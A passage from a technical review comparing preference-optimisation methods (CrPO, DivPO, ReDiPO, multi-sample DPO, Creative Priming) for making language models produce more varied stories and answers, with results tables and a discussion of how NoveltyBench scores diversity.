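A deviation is more reliable when it is calculated from dozens of responses instead of one or three, and few MuCE prompts have the two-response problem. The labels also measure creativity more directly than votes do. But 142 prompts are a narrow basis for learning to respond to new ones. Only 1,498 of the pairs, fewer than 4%, contain stories, while 40% contain scientific hypotheses, experiments or research questions. Requiring full agreement may also remove texts that readers disagree about, which could include some of the most unusual.

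### Results on held-out tasks

The researchers started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. They ran one epoch of SFT on 5,285 highly rated responses, then one epoch of DPO or CrPO. Since both models had already been through post-training, the experiment tests whether a model whose outputs have narrowed can become more varied again.

They tested each model on 14 prompts, with 16 responses to each. Five prompts came from tasks used in training, and nine came from poems and sentence completion, which the preference data did not include. They published only averages over all the tasks, so there are no separate figures for poems, and story-writing was not among the held-out tasks at all. Any conclusion about fiction or poetry is therefore indirect. These are the averages for Llama:

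| Terms in the weight | Novelty | Diversity | Surprise | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Llama Instruct, no further training) | 0.05 | 0.21 | 46 | 31.6 |
| Novelty | 0.10 | 0.36 | 72 | 32.6 |
| Diversity | 0.09 | 0.46 | 116 | 30.4 |
| Surprise | 0.08 | 0.44 | 231 | 27.4 |
| Novelty, diversity and surprise | 0.09 | 0.43 | 120 | 29.2 |
| All four | 0.09 | 0.39 | 97 | 33.5 |

The diversity term more than doubled Llama Instruct's diversity and slightly reduced its quality. The trends were the same for Mistral. Ismayilzada and colleagues didn't measure the pretrained Llama, so we can't tell from the increase how much of its original variety came back.

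Each single-term model did best on the score used to train it, which is evidence that weighting changes what a model writes. As in Chung and colleagues' experiments, this result doesn't show that the score measures what readers would recognise as creativity. The reward model used for the quality column is different from the one in the training weights, but the researchers trained it on MuCE preferences, so it predicts which response human raters would find more creative. By that measure, Llama Instruct was already about as good as most CrPO models.

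The surprise term is the clearest example of how optimising a flawed score can harm a model's writing. In a separate test, the models proposed uses for 25 everyday objects. The surprise-only and diversity-only models had the same diversity, 0.49, but the surprise-only model had a perplexity of 591 against 204 and a quality of 17.9 against 28.9. GPT-4o's quality was 32.9. Asked to complete a sentence about a sleepover, the surprise-only model wrote, "Operate on each other to implant a permanent adrenaline gland." Ismayilzada and colleagues describe the overall loss of quality as minimal, which is hard to accept for this model.

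Ordinary DPO on MuCE produced most of the increase in novelty and more than half of the increase in diversity. In the plots of each coefficient's effect, a model trained without added scores has a novelty of about 0.09 and a diversity between 0.35 and 0.41. This makes sense because raters had chosen the winning responses for their creativity.

The training data may also have given the models new tendencies. The paper prints one answer to the sleepover prompt from each model. GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash all describe a fort made of pillows or blankets. Ordinary DPO, the model with all four terms and the model with novelty and quality terms all describe an experiment. One answer per model proves little, but the experiments are what one might expect after training on so many scientific tasks, and they illustrate how a model can swap one common idea for another.

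### Adding the quality score

Adding quality to the other three terms raised the quality score from 29.2 to 33.5, but diversity fell from 0.43 to 0.39 and surprise from 120 to 97. When Ismayilzada and colleagues added quality to a single term, quality also improved and the score that term targeted fell. They interpret this as a trade-off between quality and other aspects of creativity.

Some of the loss may come simply from adding another number to the weights. Suppose two winners have diversity scores of 0.1 and 0.9, so the more unusual one counts nine times as much. If both have a quality score of 0.5, their weights become 0.6 and 1.4, and the ratio falls to 2.3. Adding the same quality score to both has weakened the emphasis on diversity. The minimum weight of 0.1 that Chung and colleagues tried had a similar effect without any quality score. A fair test would compare the quality term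 with a constant of the same average size.

The researchers also compared CrPO with methods that need no training. Min-p sampling, which excludes tokens that are too unlikely relative to the most likely one, raised Llama Instruct's diversity only from 0.21 to 0.22. Asking GPT-4o to brainstorm uses for an object, consider their drawbacks and propose alternatives raised its diversity from 0.18 to 0.28 but lowered its quality from 32.9 to 22.0. The CrPO models also had high novelty scores on NoveltyBench, an external benchmark.

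### Varying the coefficients

Ismayilzada and colleagues tried coefficients from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.5 and averaged the results over three training runs. For most scores, 0.5 gave the largest gain, and higher values added little or slightly reduced the score. Quality was highest at 1.

A larger novelty coefficient generally increased surprise, but a larger surprise coefficient seemed to reduce novelty. Novelty and diversity tended to rise together, while surprise and diversity had no clear relationship. Increasing novelty, surprise or diversity lowered quality somewhat.

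The published loss makes the advice about 0.5 hard to interpret. If only one term is active, its coefficient multiplies every pair's loss by the same amount, so 0.5 and 2 give the same relative weights and optimum. Raising the coefficient then works like raising the learning rate, and the widely used Adam optimiser cancels much of that effect. A coefficient of 0 would make the loss zero, so the model would learn nothing. But in an earlier version of the paper, Ismayilzada and colleagues describe the zero setting as a model without any injection, which presumably means ordinary DPO.

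One possible explanation is that the code adds the scores to a base weight of 1. A coefficient of 0.5 would then give weights between 1 and 1.5, and a coefficient of 2 weights between 1 and 3. The coefficient would control how strongly the score matters, but the method would no longer contain diversified DPO as a special case. Anyone copying the 0.5 setting should check the code before relying on the printed formula.

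### Human comparisons

For the human evaluation, 15 people recruited online compared completions of four sentences and chose the more creative one from each pair, without knowing that models had written them. Ismayilzada and colleagues tested five versions of CrPO against four other models in 320 comparisons, or 16 for each pairing. The table gives the number that CrPO won:

| Terms in the weight | Against ordinary DPO | Against GPT-4o | Against Llama Instruct | Against SFT |
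|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Diversity | 11 | 6 | 3 | 16 |
| Surprise | 7 | 9 | 7 | 15 |
| Novelty, diversity and surprise | 9 | 9 | 11 | 16 |
| All four | 8 | 7 | 9 | 15 |
| Total out of 80 | 41 | 37 | 36 | 74 |

Ismayilzada and colleagues single out the model with novelty, diversity and surprise terms because it won more than half of its comparisons with every opponent. But its 11 wins out of 16 against Llama Instruct are not strong evidence, because a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven about one time in five. CrPO has a clear advantage only over SFT. Across all five versions, it won 41 of 80 comparisons with ordinary DPO.

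The diversity-only model, which is close to diversified DPO, won 3 of 16 comparisons with Llama Instruct. That could be chance too, because the table contains so many pairings. The judges also compared single answers, so they couldn't reward a model for giving a varied set. The researchers had chosen each model's four best answers to each sentence by adding up the automatic scores for novelty, diversity, surprise and quality, so the comparison is weak evidence about typical answers. Agreement between judges was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46.

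### Unsafe and toxic responses

Ismayilzada and colleagues noticed that CrPO models were more likely to produce unsafe or toxic responses, even to prompts that did not ask for them. They describe this as a qualitative observation and give no rates, safety benchmark results or comparison between the terms, so readers cannot tell how large the effect is or whether ordinary DPO on the same data would have caused it.

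The data are one likely cause. MuCE includes 424 preference pairs, about 1% of the total, from tests of malevolent creativity, which ask people how they would take revenge on or sabotage someone. In one published example, a plan to ruin another student's notebook is rated much higher than "I will not do the above". Pairs like that would teach a model to prefer sabotage to refusal, although the minimum score of 20 may have removed many refusals from the training data.

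The surprise term could make the problem worse. An instruction-tuned model such as Gemma usually gives harmful text a low probability, so harmful winners may have high perplexity and get extra weight. To separate these causes, one could train ordinary DPO and CrPO with and without the malevolent pairs and measure how often each model gives harmful answers to harmless prompts. The researchers advise against using their models where safety is critical.

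### Choosing terms and coefficients

A developer should first train ordinary DPO on the best available preference pairs, since that step accounted for much of the improvement on MuCE. If the goal is more varied stories from one prompt, diversity is the natural term to add next, because it is the only one of the four that measures distance between whole responses. A quality term is probably more useful with noisy labels, such as Reddit votes, than with careful ratings. If a story must be good to count at all, multiplying its diversity and quality scores makes more sense than adding them.

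The case for the other two terms, surprise and novelty, is weaker in fiction. Ismayilzada and colleagues suggest that surprise drives plot twists, but perplexity measures how unlikely the wording is. Anyone who uses perplexity should take its logarithm, cap the highest values and keep its coefficient small. The novelty score should use a signed difference, because an absolute one also rewards a narrow vocabulary. Even then, it won't detect a borrowed plot.

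The developer should rescale the combined weights to an average of 1 before comparing coefficients, so that changing a coefficient alters the balance between terms but not the overall size of the loss. Equal coefficients for diversity and quality are a reasonable starting point, but the published sweep apparently varied one term at a time and doesn't show which mixture is best. Reading the 50 most heavily weighted winners before training takes an hour or two and would catch many of the misspelt, irrelevant or malicious texts that were wrongly scored as creative.

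## Choosing rare examples instead of weighting them

A developer can also keep the DPO loss unchanged and change which pairs go into it. DivPO and ReDiPO, the two main methods of this kind, make an unusual response the winner and drop most of the others. Their original experiments used model-written responses, so they required a reward model in place of readers' votes but not prompts that many people had answered.

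### How DivPO builds a pair

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, build one pair per prompt in five steps:

1. Sample a set of responses from the model.
2. Score each response with a reward model.
3. Put the responses with scores near the top into one pool and those with scores near the bottom into another.
4. Make the most unusual response in the top pool the winner.
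5. Make the least unusual response in the bottom pool the loser.

A threshold $\rho$ sets the score range each pool covers, as a share of the range between the lowest and highest scores. If scores run from 2 to 10 and $\rho$ is 25%, the top pool starts at 8 and the bottom pool ends at 4. At $\rho=0$ the method pairs the best response with the worst, which is a common way to build pairs for ordinary DPO. At 50% it uses every response. Training then uses the ordinary DPO loss, with $\beta=0.1$.

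Outliers can shrink these pools to a single story each. Suppose eight stories score 10, 6, 6, 6, 5, 5, 5 and 1, and $\rho$ is 30%. The top pool then contains only the 10 and the bottom pool only the 1, which leaves the diversity step nothing to choose between. *Diverse, not Short* (2025), which includes DivPO as a comparison, instead puts scores at or above the 75th percentile in the top pool and scores at or below the 25th in the bottom pool. Because of ties, each pool would then hold four of the eight stories.

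Lanchantin and colleagues tried three measures of how unusual a response is: its improbability under the model, the rarity of its words among the other responses, and a larger language model's judgement. Improbability worked best on their story task, but like perplexity it depends more on a story's wording than on its plot. It also rates longer texts as more unusual unless the developer divides the score by length.

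### DivPO's results on personas and stories

The 74.6% increase in story diversity reported in the abstract comes from a test in which models listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title, without writing the story. Lanchantin and colleagues sampled 16 lists per title, counted the distinct words and scored quality with a reward model called ArmoRM. With $\rho=30\%$, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct trained with DivPO produced 74.6% more distinct words than the same model trained with DPO, and its quality score was 6.4% lower. For the title "The Eyes of the World", the DPO model used 31 different words and repeated "witness" 11 times, while the DivPO model used 58 different words, none more than five times.

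To get full stories, they gave each list to the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which wrote a one-paragraph story from it. The trained models therefore supplied only the five words:

| Model that supplied the words | Distinct words in the stories | ArmoRM score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Instruct, no further training | 766 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, $\rho=10\%$ | 737 | 0.1625 |
| DivPO, $\rho=30\%$ | 814 | 0.1600 |
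| DivPO, $\rho=50\%$ | 921 | 0.1528 |

At $\rho=30\%$ the gain over DPO shrinks to 15%. None of the tested values of $\rho$ beat the original model on both distinct words and quality. The experiment shows that more varied keywords lead to more varied paragraphs, but it doesn't test whether a model trained with DivPO writes more varied stories by itself.

The evidence from invented characters is stronger. Models produced a first name, a city of birth and an occupation 10,000 times, and Lanchantin and colleagues counted what share of the valid answers were distinct. After offline training the average share was 20% for DPO and about 45% for DivPO, compared with 24% for the original model. With on-policy training, DPO fell to 8.5% while DivPO reached 54.1%. (The abstract's "45.6% more diverse" appears to be the difference between these two shares in percentage points. As a ratio, it is more than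 a sixfold increase.)

On-policy DivPO has an advantage over fixed deviation weights because it compares each response with what the model currently writes. If a name becomes common, responses that use it are no longer likely to be chosen as the preferred example and may start to be chosen as the rejected one.

### ReDiPO and the base model's lost answers

DivPO can only choose among responses the model already gives. If an instruction-tuned model answers the house prompt with 16 ghost stories, the most unusual one is still a ghost story. *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment* (Samuel, Chang and Iyyer, 2026) therefore takes some of its candidates from the base model.

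They sampled 16 responses from the base model and 16 from its instruction-tuned version for each of about 5,500 prompts, which covered creative writing, brainstorming and open questions. The tuned model then rewrote the base model's responses in its own style, with instructions to keep the subject, answer, stance, tone and facts. For example, a rambling base-model story about neighbours who keep bees in the parlour would become a tidier story about the same neighbours.

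One of the paper's authors checked 30 rewrites for each model. The rewrites fully preserved the topic in 24 cases for Llama-3.1-8B, 21 for OLMo-3-7B and 15 for Qwen3-4B. Some of Qwen's base responses were empty or incoherent, so they had no topic to preserve.

Rewriting preserves variety in plot better than variety in style. Post-training narrows a model's style too, so whatever the tuned model rewrites will probably come out in its usual style. ReDiPO could restore unusual plots and still produce narrators who all sound alike. Samuel and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure variety in style or in long-form creative writing.

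A small OpenAI model then removed unsafe responses, which made up only 1–2% of the total. A reward model scored how well each remaining response followed the instruction, and the researchers dropped any that scored below 85% of the tuned model's average for that prompt. This removed between 48% and 59% of the responses that had passed the safety filter. Reward scores can be negative, and when the average is negative, the cut-off is stricter than the average itself. For example, an average of −10 gives a cut-off of −8.5.

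The filtering also removed prompts with fewer than ten remaining responses, or fewer than two from the base model. This left 3,452 prompts for Qwen but only 1,925 for Llama, about a third of Llama's original set.

To decide which response adds something new, Samuel and colleagues measured the distance to its nearest neighbour:

$$m_i=1-\max_{j\neq i}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

A response's deviation is its average distance to all the other responses, so two copies of the bee comedy among many ghost stories would both have high deviations. But their nearest-neighbour distances would be zero, because each copy's nearest neighbour is the other, and the second copy adds no diversity.

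The researchers then paired responses whose reward scores differed by no more than 6 points and made the one with the larger $m_i$ the winner. For each prompt, they ranked the pairs by the difference in $m_i$, used each response in at most 16 pairs and kept the top quarter. Finally, they trained the tuned model on these pairs for one epoch with ordinary DPO. Because the rewards are closely matched, the label mostly reflects which response is more unusual, whereas in DivPO the winner is both better and more unusual than the loser.

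### What ReDiPO preserved

ReDiPO increased the number of distinct answers on the benchmark NoveltyBench for all three models. The tests in the next table check whether the models remained good assistants. MT-Bench rates conversations from 1 to 10, IFEval checks instructions such as word limits, and Arena-Hard compares answers to difficult prompts with GPT-4o's. HarmBench measures how often a model complies with a harmful request, so lower is better. Each cell gives the score before and after ReDiPO:

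| Test | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.45 → 7.04 | 6.92 → 6.96 | 6.48 → 6.59 |
| IFEval | 81.7% → 81.2% | 82.3% → 84.3% | 74.3% → 68.4% |
| Arena-Hard | 28.8% → 28.5% | 14.0% → 14.0% | 19.3% → 18.6% |
| HarmBench | 4.2% → 2.9% | 10.4% → 8.3% | 22.5% → 19.2% |

Most scores barely changed. The clearest exception is Llama's IFEval score, which fell by six points, though it fell further under ordinary DPO (to 64.5%) and DivPO (to 60.4%). Samuel and colleagues report reductions on HarmBench, but the confidence intervals before and after training overlap for every model, and each result comes from a single training run. It is safer to conclude that ReDiPO didn't make the models noticeably more willing to comply with harmful requests.

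Ablations on OLMo suggest that the choice of pairs matters most. Pairing the same responses at random removed about nine-tenths of the gain in distinct answers, and skipping the rewriting removed about two-fifths of it.

In one example close to fiction, the researchers asked Qwen for a monster and a short backstory for a game about a child lost underground. The original tuned model kept producing translucent spirits of lost children. After ReDiPO training, the researchers counted ten different kinds of monster in ten answers, including a spider that absorbs the void and a sentinel made of obsidian. Four of the ten names still contained "Glimmer", a word the original model used often.

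Samuel and colleagues also compared ReDiPO with diversified DPO on Qwen, using 5,500 of the Reddit story prompts. Diversified DPO gave more distinct answers on NoveltyBench but did much worse on the other tests. It scored 5.29 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.38 for ReDiPO, and 56.6% on IFEval, compared with 81.7%. It also complied with 29.6% of harmful requests, while ReDiPO complied with 7.5%.

This comparison doesn't separate the effect of weighting from that of selection, because Diversified DPO learnt from Reddit users' stories, while ReDiPO learnt from text in the tuned model's own style. Ordinary DPO on the same Reddit stories might have done similar damage, but the researchers didn't report that test. The result is still a reason for caution about training a general assistant on forum fiction. A lower score on coding questions hardly matters for a model that will only write stories, though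 the harmful answers might matter.

### Comparing groups of stories

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons*, take a different approach and compare whole groups of responses. Their multi-sample DPO replaces the winner's log-ratio with the average over $k$ preferred responses, and does the same for the loser:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(\bar h_w-\bar h_l)\big)$$

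Here $\bar h_w$ is the average log-ratio of the preferred group and $\bar h_l$ is that of the rejected group. No term in this loss measures how varied a group is. If the preferred group is a ghost story and a comedy, and the rejected group is two copies of that ghost story, one copy cancels on each side and training favours the comedy over the ghost story. Any pressure towards variety has to come from how the developer puts the groups together.

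For their fiction experiment, Wang and colleagues used more than 8,000 prompts and had Llama 3-8B write five preferred stories for each, asking for fantasy, science fiction, mystery, romance and horror. The rejected stories came from the older Llama 2-7B, prompted without a genre. With $k=5$, the trained model scored 11.48 out of 14 for quality with GPT-4o as judge, compared with 10.57 for ordinary DPO. Its genres were also closer to an even split, with a KL divergence from uniform of 0.142 against 0.170 for DPO. The share of distinct two-word sequences hardly changed (0.187 to 0.192).

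The DPO baseline used only one preferred and one rejected story per prompt, so some of the improvement may come from training on more stories. In a separate experiment on general instructions, comparing groups helped when the labels were noisy but had little or no advantage when GPT-4o had labelled the comparisons. This makes group comparison more attractive for Reddit votes than for careful ratings.

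### Selection applied to the four stories

The four stories about the inherited house help compare weighting with selection. Ghost stories A, B and C have deviations of 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50, and the bee comedy D has a deviation of 0.75. Suppose a reward model scores A at 8, B at 4, C at 3 and D at 7.

With $\rho=30\%$, DivPO's top pool contains A and D, and its bottom pool contains B and C. DivPO picks D as the chosen story because it is more unusual than A, and B as the rejected story because it is less unusual than C. The developer has to measure deviation against all four stories, because within a pool of two, both stories would have the same deviation.

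ReDiPO would discard a prompt with only four responses, but we can still apply its pairing rule if we ignore the filters and allow a difference of one point in reward. The nearest-neighbour distances are 0.20 for both A and B, 0.30 for C and 0.70 for D. Two pairs have similar enough rewards. D is preferred to A with a distance gap of 0.50, and C is preferred to B with a gap of 0.10. If we keep the half of the pairs with the larger gaps, only D over A remains.

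| Method | Pairs that affect training | Stories left out |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | A over C | B, D |
| Diversified DPO, with A over C and D over B | D over B, at 2.8 times the usual strength | A, C |
| DivPO | D over B | A, C |
| ReDiPO's pairing rule | D over A | B, C |

Diversified DPO and DivPO both train only on D over B, because Diversified DPO gives A over C a weight of zero. They differ here only in how strongly they train on that pair. ReDiPO trains the model to prefer D to A, even though A has the higher score, because its pairing rule treats a one-point difference as a tie.

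Suppose the comedy is poor, so D scores 3 and C scores 7. DivPO pairs C with B and leaves out D. Diversified DPO, given the pairs A over D and C over B, also learns only from the second, at a strength of 0.8. ReDiPO's pairing rule does worse. It makes D over B the top pair, because the two have similar low scores and D is much more unusual. The quality filter therefore has to remove D before the pairing starts.

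All three methods are vulnerable when a poor but unusual story gets a good label. In diversified DPO, a jumbled story must first get more votes than the story it is paired with, but if it does, the weight increases the mistake's effect on training. In DivPO, a single inflated reward score is enough to put the story in the top pool, where it is likely to be chosen as the preferred response because it is unusual. Sampling more responses gives DivPO more good stories to choose from, but also gives the reward model more chances to make this mistake.

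### When to weight and when to select

| | Diversified DPO | DivPO | ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses per prompt | At least three, preferably many more | Enough to put several in each pool | 32 sampled, at least 10 left after filtering |
| Quality information | A winner for each pair | A score for every response and a threshold | A score for every response, a cut-off and a tolerance |
| Text used in the original experiments | Human-written | Model-written | Model-written, partly from the base model |
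| Main safeguard against poor rare responses | The preference label | The top pool | The quality filter |

Weighting is the better choice for a developer who has a large archive of human stories with several answers to each prompt. DivPO makes one pair from each set of responses, so it discards 14 stories from a set of 16. This hardly matters when a model can write more, but human stories take hours to write, and the model would rarely produce ones like them. Weighting also needs no threshold, which helps when the only sign of quality is a noisy vote. Selection was a poor fit for the Reddit data in the earlier comparison because most prompts had too few responses for DivPO's filter.

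DivPO makes more sense when human responses are scarce, sampling takes little compute and the developer trusts the reward model. The model must also be able to produce some good, unusual stories. A developer can check this before training by sampling 16 stories for each of a few dozen prompts and reading the top pool for each prompt. If the stories in each pool all have the same plot, changing $\rho$ won't help. On-policy training is another reason to choose DivPO, because the selection then changes as the model's writing changes.

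ReDiPO suits a developer who wants an existing assistant to give more varied answers without losing its other abilities. It requires access to the base model, so it can't be used on models released only in their tuned version. It takes a moderate amount of computing time, with all the published experiments together using about 250–300 hours on a single GPU. For fiction, the developer should compare some base-model stories with their rewrites before training, because rewriting can remove an unusual voice even when it keeps the plot.

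A developer could also combine selection and weighting by using a quality threshold to choose winners from human stories and then weighting the remaining pairs by deviation. But choosing the most unusual story in each top pool and then giving it extra weight would count rarity twice, so it is better if only one of the two steps favours unusual stories.

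## What NoveltyBench measures and how these methods score on it

NoveltyBench counts how many different answers a model gives to the same prompt. Researchers have used it to test ReDiPO, CrPO and diversified DPO, so it is the closest thing to a common scale for these methods. Despite its name, it measures diversity rather than novelty, because it compares a model's answers only with each other and not with existing writing. Many of its prompts also don't ask for stories or poems.

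### Prompts, groups and scores

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, collected 1,100 prompts that a roomful of people would answer in many different ways. They wrote 100 of these themselves, in four categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Randomness | Roll an imaginary 20-sided die |
| Factual knowledge | Name a capital city in Africa |
| Creative writing | Tell a riddle |
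| Subjectivity | Say which car was the best to buy in 2023 |

The other 1,000 prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o picked out the prompts that allow many good answers, and its choices matched human labels in 85 of 100 cases.

The model answers each prompt ten times at a temperature of 1.0, without seeing its earlier answers. A classifier sorts the answers into groups. Two answers belong in the same group if someone who has read one would gain little from reading the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names belong in the same group, and answers that differ only in tone, style or length are supposed to be grouped together too.

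Zhang and colleagues trained the classifier by fine-tuning DeBERTa, a small language model, on 1,000 pairs of answers they had labelled. The classifier compares each new answer with one randomly chosen member of every existing group. The answer joins the first group that matches, or starts a new group if none does. The number of groups is the "distinct" score, which runs from 1 to 10.

A second score, utility, also takes quality into account. It assumes that after each answer the user asks for another with probability $p=0.8$ and otherwise stops. An answer earns points only if it is the first of its group:

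$$\mathrm{utility}_k=\frac{1-p}{1-p^k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}p^{\,i-1}\,n_i\,u_i$$

Here $k$ is the number of answers, $n_i$ is 1 if answer $i$ starts a new group and 0 otherwise, and $u_i$ is the answer's quality rating from 1 to 10. The ratings come from Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, the reward model also used for CrPO's quality term. The fraction in front scales the result so that ten different answers, all rated 10, have a utility of 10.

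### Ten poems in four groups

Suppose a model writes ten short poems about the inherited house. Six are about a ghost at the window, two about the bees, one about the solicitor's letter and one about the garden. They arrive in the order ghost, ghost, bees, ghost, ghost, letter, ghost, bees, garden, ghost. The distinct score is 4, and only four poems contribute to utility:

| Position | Subject | Quality | Weight | Contribution |
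|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ghost | 8 | 1.00 | 8.00 |
| 3 | Bees | 7 | 0.64 | 4.48 |
| 6 | Letter | 5 | 0.33 | 1.64 |
| 9 | Garden | 9 | 0.17 | 1.51 |

The contributions add up to 15.63, and multiplying by the fraction in front, 0.224, gives a utility of 3.5. The garden poem is the best of the ten but adds the least, because few users would read that far. If the same four poems had come first, the utility would have been 4.8. These chance effects of order mostly average out over many prompts.

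Utility still rewards variety heavily. Ten copies of a perfect answer score only 2.2, while ten different answers, each rated a poor 3, score 3.0. This helps explain some of the original results, of which these are a selection:

| Model | Distinct | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion parameters | 3.03 | 3.77 |
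| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 5.24 | 3.76 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.20 | 3.39 |

The smallest Llama gave the most varied answers of the 20 models tested, but its low utility suggests that many of those answers were bad. Larger models in a family tended to give less varied answers, but Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters scored 2.49, below the 405-billion-parameter model.

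Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 handwritten prompts. Their answers were more varied than those of most models, although all eight researchers worked or studied at the same institution.

### Novelty against existing text

To measure novelty in the ordinary sense, a researcher has to compare a text with earlier writing. Creativity Index, for example, estimates how much of a text can be pieced together from passages already on the web. A model that recites ten famous poems would get a perfect distinct score of 10 but a very low Creativity Index.

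Diversified DPO, CrPO and ReDiPO appear to have no published Creativity Index scores, so it is unknown whether their extra variety consists of new ideas or a wider selection of familiar ones. Comparing diversified DPO's output with published Reddit stories would be especially useful, because it trains on them.

### ReDiPO and diversified DPO

Samuel and colleagues used the 100 handwritten prompts, with ten answers to each. The table gives the distinct scores:

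| Model | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 8.78 | 8.17 | 8.79 |
| Instruction-tuned | 2.56 | 5.57 | 5.16 |
| Instruction-tuned, asked for unusual answers | 3.75 | 6.34 | 5.21 |
| Ordinary DPO | 2.56 | 5.17 | 3.67 |
| DivPO | 2.57 | 5.23 | 4.97 |
| ReDiPO | 6.00 | 7.43 | 7.42 |

ReDiPO closed 55% of the gap in distinct score between the tuned model and the base model for Qwen, 72% for OLMo and 62% for Llama. However, the distinct score also counts a base model's off-topic rambles as new answers, and Samuel and colleagues don't report the utility score, which would have penalised those rambles.

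Their paper also reports results for diversified DPO on Qwen3-4B. Its distinct score was 6.83, compared with 5.88 for a version of ReDiPO trained on the same 5,500 Reddit prompts and 2.56 for the original tuned model. The 95% intervals for the two trained models are close but do not overlap. By this measure, diversified DPO gave the most varied answers of any trained version of Qwen in the study.

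It is unclear how much of the rise from 2.56 to 6.83 came from the weights, because there is no ordinary DPO model trained on the same stories to compare against. There is also no utility score, which matters because ten stories with different plots would get a distinct score of 10 even if they all broke off in the middle. Unfinished stories were a serious problem in the independent rerun by Solati Dehkordi and Lampos.

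### CrPO and the SFT result

Ismayilzada and colleagues tested CrPO on the same 100 prompts. They plotted the scores but gave no table of them. The CrPO models gave more varied answers than the existing models and scored well on quality. But the SFT model, which was trained only to imitate highly rated answers, scored highest on quality, beating the existing models by a large margin and the CrPO models by a smaller one.

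This was surprising because SFT had the lowest quality in Ismayilzada and colleagues' own tests, and human judges had clearly preferred CrPO. The results may differ partly because their quality score predicted human ratings of creativity, whereas NoveltyBench uses a general reward model.

The "quality" in their plot is also probably the utility score. They say their finding agrees with the original NoveltyBench results, in which small models often beat large ones on quality. In those results, the small models' advantage was in utility, not in the quality of a single answer. If the plot does show utility, SFT's lead already includes credit for variety. Since SFT gave fewer distinct answers than CrPO, the reward model must generally have rated SFT's distinct answers higher, or SFT must have produced them earlier.

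CrPO did not score highest on NoveltyBench, even though its versions with a quality term had an advantage. They gave extra weight to training answers that the Skywork reward model rated highly, and NoveltyBench uses the same model to score results.

Ismayilzada and colleagues reported in 2025 that CrPO had the highest novelty on the public NoveltyBench leaderboard, though the ranking may have changed since. First place on the distinct score alone would also be weak evidence of good writing, since untuned base models score above 8.

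### Stories averaged with dice rolls

The overall scores combine all the categories, so they don't measure how much any of these methods improves stories or poems. Suppose a quarter of the prompts ask for creative writing and a model averages 5 in every category. If training raises the other three categories to 9 and leaves creative writing unchanged, the overall average rises to 8.

Factual prompts can produce large gains. When Samuel and colleagues asked for one style of combat sport, Llama with ordinary DPO answered "boxing" all ten times. After ReDiPO, it answered boxing four times, wrestling and karate twice each, and judo and Brazilian jiu-jitsu once each. Those four extra sports raise the distinct score as much as four extra plots would, but they require much less invention.

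Counting distinct answers is harder for creative prompts. For the underground-monster prompt described earlier, the paper lists ten distinct answers out of ten for ReDiPO, eight for ordinary DPO and six for the original tuned model. These totals match the number of different names, but ordinary DPO and the original model both kept producing the same child spirit. Under NoveltyBench's rule about character names, most of those answers should fall into one group. The ReDiPO monsters look more varied, and the gap between ten and eight greatly understates the difference.

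### Creative Priming and DGRPO

Albalak and colleagues used the same prompts to compare Diversified GRPO (DGRPO), their on-policy version of diversified DPO, with DARLING and with their own method, Creative Priming. DGRPO's reward is a response's quality times its mean distance from the rest of the group. DARLING replaces that distance with the share of the group that a classifier labels as different from the response.

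Creative Priming trains a separate model to write a short piece of advice, called a primer, for each prompt. For the inherited house, a primer might suggest starting from an object the previous owner should not have had. A second model, which stays frozen, is given the prompt and the primer and writes the story. Training rewards a primer when the resulting stories are good, differ from each other and differ from the stories other primers produce. It also rewards primers for being specific to the prompt and different from each other.

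All three methods started from Qwen3-8B, and each trained model generated 64 responses per prompt. Albalak and colleagues used the NoveltyBench classifier to count the distinct responses, first among all 64 and then only among those that passed two tests. A larger Qwen model had to rate the response at least as good as the original model's average for that prompt, and the response had to be at a cosine distance of at least 0.2 from the nearest of 64 responses by the original model.

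"Novel" here means unlike what Qwen3-8B usually writes, which is a third meaning alongside difference within a set and difference from existing text. Albalak and colleagues chose it because it is hard to check whether an idea is new in human history. They also argue that the gap between what is new to a model and what is new to people is shrinking as models absorb more of what people have written. But a model can know an idea without often using it. If Qwen usually names Conor McGregor when asked for a UFC fighter, it may get credit for naming Royce Gracie, even though that answer isn't new to people.

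Each method also had a version with an extra reward for distance from the original model's responses:

| Method | Distinct, out of 64 | Novel, good and distinct | Judged quality, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18.1 | – | 90.5 |
| DGRPO | 37.1 | 6.0 | 87.5 |
| DARLING | 20.5 | 1.8 | 93.6 |
| Creative Priming | 39.5 | 16.1 | 88.2 |
| DGRPO, extra reward | 33.4 | 7.6 | 77.3 |
| DARLING, extra reward | 28.1 | 16.4 | 88.4 |
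| Creative Priming, extra reward | 45.3 | 22.8 | 85.7 |

In their introduction, Albalak and colleagues compare Creative Priming's score of 22.8 with the scores of two directly trained models, 16.4 for DARLING and 7.6 for DGRPO, both with the extra reward. Without that reward, DGRPO is closer to diversified DPO and scored 6.0.

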